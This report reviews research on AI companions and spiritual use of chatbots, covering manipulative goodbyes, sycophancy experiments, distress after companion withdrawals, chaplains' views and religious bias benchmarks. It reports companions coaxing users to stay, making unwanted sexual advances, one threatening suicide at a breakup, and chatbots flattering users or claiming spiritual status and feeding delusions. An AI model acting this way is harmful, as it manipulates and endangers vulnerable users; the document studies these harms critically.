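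A mediation analysis found that curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained why people stayed longer after the app's manipulative goodbyes. About three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to go, and many were just being polite. The extra time was short, and in another experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so the tactics could backfire on the company.

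In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) found similar behaviour in real relationships. They interviewed 16 people who had had an AI partner when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and made unwanted sexual advances. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The study shows that these things happen but not how often, since the sample was small and included people the researchers approached because they had posted about their experiences.

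The proposed chain from profit to loneliness therefore has one well-tested link.

| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Commercial pressure makes companions clingy | Suggestive: clingy replies on five commercial apps, none on one wellness app |
| Clingy replies keep people talking | Randomised experiment, but only for a single session |
| Longer use reduces contact with people | Correlations |
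| Less contact makes users lonelier or less happy | Correlations |

The first link is weak partly because companions could pick up jealous language from the fiction and online posts in their training data, without anyone at the company intending it. A comparison with other wellness apps would also be more convincing, given De Freitas's financial ties to Flourish.

### Sycophancy in emotional support

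Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. A person who describes a fight with their sister may feel understood when a chatbot takes their side, but lose the chance to hear that they were unfair. Twelve interviewees in *Generative Confidants* (2026) worried about sycophancy, and some feared becoming dependent on a system that never challenged them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In the longest, 1,364 US adults either discussed personal problems with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks or used no chatbot for the study. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot users to a version that supported their views, challenged them or stayed neutral.

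People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they did not spend less time with others. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points.

This is good evidence that flattery can make human company seem less satisfying even when people see just as much of each other. The effect was small, and the test conditions favoured finding one, because the researchers chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. The comparison measures the effect of flattery, not of using AI. Mood did not differ between the versions.

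Letting users choose a style may not solve the problem. When another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to. They did not rate its advice as more useful.

### Privacy and hidden distress

People have to disclose private things to get emotional support, so the company running an AI companion may end up with a record of their diagnoses, affairs and fears. A leak or a change of owner could expose that record. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), some users protected themselves by withholding their real names, while others knowingly accepted the risk because they valued the companion. The interviews show that users face this risk, but they don't measure how many have been harmed.

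A more immediate danger is that a person in serious distress tells only a chatbot. One of Elon's respondents described telling AI the full extent of their depression while pretending to be fine so that family and friends wouldn't worry. Confiding in a chatbot may be better than telling nobody, but it may also give some people just enough relief that they never ask for help.

An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives the second possibility some support. After one conversation, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly than those who had used a neutral one that they had talked about their problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). They also expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort. However, the study concerned ordinary personal problems and did not track whether people later spoke to anyone.

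A chatbot also cannot visit a user in person, and it may handle a crisis badly. De Freitas's review cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to messages about self-harm or severe depression. In a survey of teenagers cited in the same review, a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation.

### The downsides users report

Rainie and Husser asked companion users whether AI sometimes has various unwelcome effects. The last column converts the answers to shares of all adult internet users.

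| At times, AI … | Companion users | All adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| agrees with them too much | 35% | 9.5% |
| wants to keep them talking | 27% | 7.3% |
| makes them feel less in touch with reality | 15% | 4.1% |
| makes them feel lonely | 7% | 1.9% |
| discourages them from talking with other people | 6% | 1.6% |
| hurts their feelings | 4% | 1.1% |

Low percentages can still represent many people. If about 250 million American adults are online, the 6% whose AI discourages contact with others are about 4 million people, or between 3 and 5 million after allowing for sampling error. But "at times" could mean once, and feeling less in touch with reality could mean anything from absorption in a story to a delusion.

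The percentages also include people who use chatbots only for fun. If everyone who said AI makes them lonely were in the half who talk to it about personal problems or feelings, they would make up 14% of that half.

Users may notice excessive agreement more easily than increased loneliness. Excessive agreement appears in the chatbot's replies, and ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) often found obvious flattery irritating. To notice that a chatbot has made them lonelier, users would have to compare their lives with how they would have gone without it, including any friends they might have made in the time they spent chatting.

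Small effects are even harder to notice. The difference of 0.20 standard deviations in the three-week study means that a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. No individual could detect that in their own life, but across hundreds of millions of users it could affect a great many friendships.

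Most companion users predict that AI will increase isolation and loneliness in society, but only 7% say it makes them lonely. They may be overlooking harm to themselves, or they may be right that other people are more at risk. One in five had used AI to assess whether their use was healthy or dependent, which is sensible only if the chatbot will give an unwelcome answer.

### When a companion changes or disappears

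When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, users reacted as if they had lost a human partner, according to researcher Ciriello in an article published by the Australian Psychological Society. In a study that De Freitas cites, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and a pet was the only thing they expected to mourn more.

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company withdrew an AI companion, changed it or restricted its use. For 19 of them, they had enough data to analyse Reddit forums about the product from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They used software to classify 7.1 million posts and comments for signs of distress.

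To separate the effect of the change from other events, the researchers also tracked forums about films, mental health and Alexa. Their model works roughly like this:

expected distress = usual level + earlier trend + changes in the other forums + jump on the day + change in trend afterwards

The table shows the jump, or immediate effect, for an average event, and how much larger it was when the change cut off part of the relationship or when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations. Figures are changes in odds, and a dash means the researchers found no clear effect.

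| Posts expressing | Average jump | Extra if the relationship was cut off | Extra if there was no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10% | – | – |
| Stress | +6% | +12% | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | +12% | +46% | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35% | +49% |
| Depression | – | +10% | +8% |

These increases are relative, so if 2% of posts had expressed anxiety before, a 10% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%. The average increase in suicidal expression is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Stress then declined by about 0.4% a day, so the average jump would take around two weeks to disappear.

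The jumps probably overstate the effect of a typical change, because Do and colleagues included only events that had provoked a documented negative reaction, except when users lost access completely. The results also describe forums rather than individuals. Upset users may have posted more while contented ones stayed quiet, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody's mental health had changed.

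The findings still support the link that Knox and colleagues propose between losing a companion and distress. Safety or legal compliance was a reason for half of the 30 events, which poses a difficulty for regulators because a restriction that protects some users can hurt others who are already attached. Do and colleagues recommend advance notice and practical help, and cite an experiment in which a warning reduced people's sense of loss when an AI interaction ended.

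### Whether critics overstate the risks

Many users object to the assumption that they don't understand what they are doing. Sara Megan Kay, who calls her Replika her husband, says in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), "We're lonely, not stupid." In BU News Service's *Are AI relationships misunderstood?*, a community member named Storm compares AI relationships to role-playing and says they are meaningful. Storm attributes the mockery of women with AI partners to sexism.

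Katie Couric Media's *The Real Problem With AI Companions* argues that the risk of serious harm to most healthy adults appears relatively low, and that ridiculing users distracts from the companies that profit from them. None of the trials found large harm, which is consistent with the first claim, but they lasted weeks and mostly tested light use. An opinion article in the Coast Reporter also urges readers not to judge people with AI partners, but concedes that the apps have terrible privacy policies and that companies can change the service without warning.

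The stigma around AI companionship may itself harm users. One young adult in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) felt ashamed after reading comments that people turn to AI because no one loves them. Another said the worst part of having an AI partner was being unable to tell anyone. People in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) hid their relationships so that others would not call them delusional, and some found relief in online communities of users.

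Secrecy could also make the other risks worse. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* argues that users who cannot speak openly lose the chance to think critically with others about their experiences, and so depend more on the platform. A friend can ask whether the relationship has become too much only if they know about it, and one who has heard only jokes about people with AI partners may never find out.

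Shame might explain part of the lower well-being that surveys find among companion users. If so, some of the harm that researchers attribute to chatbots would come from other people's reactions to their use. Interviews cannot show how much shame contributes. Researchers could start by asking users whether they hide the relationship, then comparing the well-being of those who do with those who don't at the same level of use.

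The grief users feel after losing an AI companion shows both that these relationships matter to them, as defenders of AI companionship say, and that a company can cause real distress by ending one.

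## Benefits and risks of spiritual reliance

Specialists in spiritual care expect AI to be good at paperwork, research and finding information, but much worse at comforting a frightened patient or leading a prayer. Many people already take questions about God and death to chatbots without consulting a specialist. Researchers know more about what specialists expect and how chatbots answer than about how relying on those answers affects people.

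### What spiritual care professionals expect

Hospital chaplains and other spiritual care providers help patients with religious needs, fear of death and questions of meaning. *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* (Winiger, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of what these professionals think of AI. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire, see how the whole panel answered, and then answer again. Because their answers are anonymous, they can change their minds without embarrassment, and no senior figure can dominate the discussion.

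The researchers invited 149 people. Of these, 102 completed the first round in 2025 and 83 completed the second, which ended in January 2026. About 60% had a background in chaplaincy or spiritual care, and the rest included theologians, doctors and ethicists. The researchers based most of the 213 items in the second round on the panel's 2,668 comments from the first.

| Task | Panellists who agreed that AI can already assist |
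|---|---|
| Administration, such as scheduling | 95% |
| Finding and providing information | 94% |
| Research on spiritual care | 84% |
| Documentation | 84% |
| Life reviews, farewell letters and advance directives | 74% |
| Creating supportive spaces, such as peer groups | 43% |
| Talking with patients | 42% |
| Rituals, such as prayers and meditations | 42% |

These answers are about what AI can do. On what it should do, 87% of the panel agreed that AI must not perform sacraments or lead rituals, and 96% supported limits on its role in moral decisions. The panel agreed less about the reasons. It reached no consensus on whether rituals performed by AI are invalid or inappropriate, and only 41% thought that moral decisions should rest with religious authorities. A hospital could therefore ban AI-led rituals without first resolving the theological disagreement.

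In the second round, 46% of panellists said the benefits of AI in spiritual care outweigh the risks, and 14% said the reverse. In the first round, 75% had agreed that the benefits are greater, but there was no option to say the two are about equal. Of those who chose a side in the second round, 76% chose the benefits, so opinion had hardly changed. The panel ranked loss of human connection as the greatest risk, followed by dehumanised care and uncritical use of AI.

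The share of panellists who agreed that AI might one day carry out some spiritual care tasks by itself rose from 54% to 80%. Other panellists' comments may have persuaded them. They had also just rated a list of tasks that included scheduling, which may have reminded them how much of the job is routine.

The panel included no patients, and 96% of its members lived in North America or Europe. Only three were Muslim and three Buddhist. Chaplains know the work well, but they also have a professional interest in believing that it requires a human. Three of the researchers were also on the panel.

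### People who do not wait for professional advice

In their published reply, *Relating to AI in Spiritual Care*, Warmenhoven, Aartsen and Notermans (2026) point out that professionals do not control how people use AI. People already turn to it with emotional and existential questions, whatever role chaplains assign to it. Elon University's survey supports this point, since about 7% of US adult internet users had explored their beliefs with AI.

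The reply cites Cole-Turner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Spirituality*, for evidence that people who shared their spiritual lives with a chatbot experienced it as a guide and companion. Cole-Turner's article is partly a proposal, describing the features a spiritual chatbot would need and early experiments in the religious use of AI. Cole-Turner concludes that such a chatbot could support spiritual growth if it balanced encouragement with honesty, but that it should not act as a pastor or priest. Feeling guided is a benefit, but it does not show that a person has grown spiritually, or that a book or a friend would have helped less.

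Critics object that a chatbot cannot take part in a spiritual relationship. Wiseman argues in *Generative AI Cannot Replace a Spiritual Companion or Spiritual Advisor* that AI does not understand what it writes and has no empathy or sense of moral context. Cox argues in the blog essay *the word became a chatbot* that Christians receive grace partly by giving it to each other, whereas a chatbot can explain forgiveness but cannot forgive anyone or need forgiveness.

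Warmenhoven and colleagues, who work in spiritual care at a Dutch hospital, also asked four AI models to act as a spiritual care provider for someone at the bedside of a dying father. The models gave information, reassured the person and treated mixed feelings as normal. One described moving closer and pausing before it replied. But the researchers thought the models treated dying as a problem to solve and could not judge which text or idea would suit a particular person at a particular moment. They also stressed that AI does not face death itself. The test covered one scenario, and the researchers judged the answers themselves, so it does not show how a grieving relative would have felt.

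Much of this dispute depends on whether spiritual care requires a certain kind of carer or only a certain result for the patient. Of the 83 members of the Delphi panel, 74 agreed that human presence gives care a depth that AI cannot replicate, and 44 agreed that care should be judged by its benefit to the patient, not by whether the carer is human. At least 35 must have agreed with both statements, so the panel did not treat the two views as opposites.

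### Praying with AI

In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked young Korean Christians how AI might affect their prayers. Eight participants first kept a prayer diary for two weeks. From the diaries and interviews, the researchers concluded that the participants valued self-reflection, calm, a religious community and, above all, an authentic connection with God.

The researchers then invented four AI services and showed illustrated descriptions of them to 21 people, five of whom had also kept diaries.

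| Imaginary service | What it would do | People willing to use it (out of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Thankful | Search messages, posts and photos for things to be grateful for | 14 |
| Prayer of the Past | Print an old entry from the user's prayer journal at an unexpected moment | 13 |
| Prayer of the Other | Show other people's anonymous prayers on related themes | 12 |
| Question for Your Prayer | Ask questions about a prayer to encourage deeper reflection | 9 |

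The service most like an AI companion, Question for Your Prayer, was the least popular, although with 21 participants the differences could be due to chance. Part of its appeal was privacy, and one woman said she would tell it things that are difficult to tell other people. Participants also liked the idea of it offering new perspectives and suggesting Bible verses suited to their situation.

Others feared AI would come between them and God. One woman said prayer might turn into a search for advice, or a talk with "a conversation partner that is not God." Another participant worried that small changes in the direction of someone's prayers could allow cult-like influences.

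People also disliked the idea of AI praying in their place. One man who kept a diary had tried ChatGPT, which wrote a complete prayer about his situation and left him nothing to work through. He preferred a Bible app that asked him questions. Some participants similarly objected to Daily Thankful because looking back over the day for things to be thankful for is part of the prayer.

Nobody in the second part of the study used a working system, so these opinions are predictions about how using one would feel. Such opinions can change with experience. The same man recalled that people considered remote worship heresy before the pandemic.

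### When chatbots leave religion out

A believer who asks a chatbot about grief may get an answer that never mentions prayer. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 27 language models on 150 questions about marriage, addiction and meaning. Most of the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, and none was directly about religion. One was "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" The researchers came from four religious universities, whose consortium released this and two other papers on AI and religion in 2026.

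The researchers used another language model to check whether each answer mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. Only about 8% did. They compared this share with how often the US adults they surveyed expected religion to come up. Axios reports the results for three topics.

| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
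| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% |

This gap is large partly because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people and models. The survey also asked about a conversation between "two ordinary people", not an answer from AI. Someone might expect a neighbour to mention God but not want a chatbot to do so. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that the two scales are not directly comparable.

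What counts as an omission is also debatable. Models lost credit for giving the age of the universe as 13.8 billion years without mentioning creation, though many people would consider that answer complete. The paper also presents one answer as silent on religion, although the answer suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor", which arguably deserved credit.

A better test is whether models mention religion more often on questions where people expect it more. Across all 343 questions, the correlation was only 0.26, so people's expectations accounted for about 7% of the variation in the models' scores. This result does not depend on the choice of 150. However, people's ratings varied little between topics, which makes a strong correlation harder to find.

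According to the paper's abstract, models mention religion more readily when answering abstract questions, such as those about the meaning of life, than practical ones, such as those about grief. But in the results for the 150 questions, grief was among the topics where models mentioned religion most. The abstract may be based on all 343 questions. Until the researchers explain this discrepancy, the evidence that chatbots neglect religion in most areas of life is stronger than the evidence about where they neglect it most.

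The researchers also gave the models no information about the user. A chatbot that knows its user is Catholic might answer differently.

### How chatbots respond to a change of faith

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), the consortium's second paper, tested whether models treat conversions evenly. The researchers wrote to each model as a lifelong member of one religion who now felt drawn to another and wanted its thoughts. They used 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which gave 182 possible changes (14 × 13) and 3,640 answers across 20 models.

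GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 answers. The researchers then calculated a preference for each group:

preference = average rating for joining − average rating for leaving

Each group's score is its average for joining minus its average for leaving, so a religion with averages of 5 and 3 would score +2. A score of zero would mean that models treated joining and leaving alike. On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism.

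The models differ in ways these averages don't show. Grok, for example, showed a negative bias towards the Bahá'í Faith, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026). Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes of faith in general, while most others tended to encourage them. The advice someone gets may therefore depend on which chatbot they use.

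Treating religions differently is not always unfair, since some do not accept converts and others make leaving difficult. One model warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that former members describe leaving as psychologically very hard. A good human adviser might mention this too. But such facts do not easily explain why different models favour different religions.

Israelsen and colleagues measured the tone of the answers but did not measure whether they affected anyone's religion. Most answers were mild, and few outright encouraged or discouraged conversion. People thinking of converting also usually talk to relatives and members of both faiths, so a chatbot's influence may be small.

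The third paper, *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied* (Carty, Fulda and Reade, 2026), reviewed more than 12,000 papers on bias in language models rather than testing chatbots. According to Baylor University, only 0.2% of those papers, or about 24, addressed religion.

Other researchers have begun to test whether chatbots represent a religion accurately. *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of AI as a spiritual companion, cites an earlier study in which the best model's answers were only 66.5% aligned with widely accepted Sunni principles. Although that study concerns a different religion, it gives some support to the worry, common among the practising Christians Barna surveyed, that AI misinterprets scripture.

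### Religious delusions

The most serious risk is that a chatbot could encourage delusions. Winiger and colleagues summarise reports of chatbots that presented themselves as links to a mystical or sacred realm, appeared to be spiritual beings themselves, or told users that they had gained access to a hidden spiritual reality. Some mental health professionals have proposed the terms "AI psychosis" and "chatbot psychosis" for severe episodes linked to heavy use. An Asia Times article describes chatbots that condoned or encouraged harm to users or other people after long, intense conversations.

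An unusual religious experience is not in itself a delusion. One of the Korean diary keepers took a Bible verse in a sermon as an answer to her prayer, as many Christians might. She also wondered whether she had interpreted it correctly, a kind of doubt that people with delusions largely lack.

A chatbot's sycophancy could help turn a user's idea into a fixed belief. Suppose a man who keeps noticing the number 11 asks a chatbot whether it is a sign. The chatbot agrees and suggests a meaning. He takes this as confirmation and asks what he has been chosen to do. A friend would probably have expressed doubt by this point. The chatbot instead builds each reply on the conversation so far, so the story becomes more detailed and seems better supported, although all of it began with his own suggestion.

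Even if a chatbot expressed doubt, a user might be able to persuade it to change its answer. *FaithfulBench* (2026), a test of AI advice to believers, cites research showing that models often change their answers, even correct ones, when users challenge them.

Case reports can show that this sequence is possible, especially if the conversations were saved, but not how often it happens. Doctors and journalists hear about the most dramatic cases, and nobody counts the people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. Some of the people affected might have become ill even without a chatbot.

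A large number of psychosis cases among chatbot users would not by itself show that chatbots cause psychosis. Suppose, using invented figures, that three in every 10,000 people develop psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 100 million chatbot users, 30,000 would become ill in a year, and many would have discussed their beliefs with a chatbot beforehand. Thousands of alarming conversations could therefore exist even if chatbots had caused none of the illness. To find out whether chatbots add to the risk, researchers would have to compare the rate of new cases among users with the rate among similar people who don't use them.

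### Certainty and losing touch with reality

The Collective Intelligence Project asked participants in its 2025 Global Dialogues how AI had affected their beliefs. After interacting with it, 44.5% felt more certain of their beliefs and 4.8% felt less certain. One would expect this if chatbots mostly agree with people, but people can also become more certain for good reasons, such as finding evidence that they were right. These figures cover beliefs in general, so they may have little to do with religion.

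One in seven participants said they had a friend who had had "reality-distorting experiences" from using AI. This does not mean that one in seven users has had such an experience, because several people can report the same friend. The share of people affected depends heavily on how many friends each participant had in mind:

share affected = 1 − (6/7)^(1/number of friends)

About 1.5% of people would be affected if each participant thought of 10 friends, or about 0.1% if each thought of 150 acquaintances. The formula assumes that affected people are spread evenly among groups of friends and that every report is accurate, and neither is likely. Some participants may have counted a friend who just talks about ChatGPT too much, while others may not know that a friend is in trouble.

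### Which risks surveys have measured

No published survey appears to have measured how often relying on AI for spiritual support harms people. The closest evidence comes from surveys of people's worries, tests of chatbots, and survey questions about AI use in general.

| Risk | Closest evidence from people | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI misinterprets scripture | Barna asked whether people worry about it | How often users are misled |
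| AI replaces clergy or a congregation | Barna asked about worries, and the Delphi panel ranked loss of human connection first | Whether users see less of their religious community |
| Prayer becomes a talk with something other than God | Interviews about imaginary services | The experience of people who pray with AI |
| Chatbots omit religion or favour one faith | A survey of what people expect in ordinary conversation | Whether the answers change anyone's beliefs or practice |
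| AI makes people too certain | Global Dialogues participants rated their own certainty | Whether the beliefs were religious or false |
| AI distorts a person's sense of reality | Global Dialogues asked about friends, and Elon asked users about themselves | Diagnoses, religious content and cause |

Existing data from Elon's survey could show whether companion users who explore their beliefs with AI are more likely to say it sometimes makes them feel less in touch with reality. Rainie and Husser asked the same 1,000 users about both, and about 260 said yes to the first question and 150 to the second. If many more than the 39 people expected by chance said yes to both, researchers would have a reason to look more closely at spiritual use, although the overlap would not show which came first.
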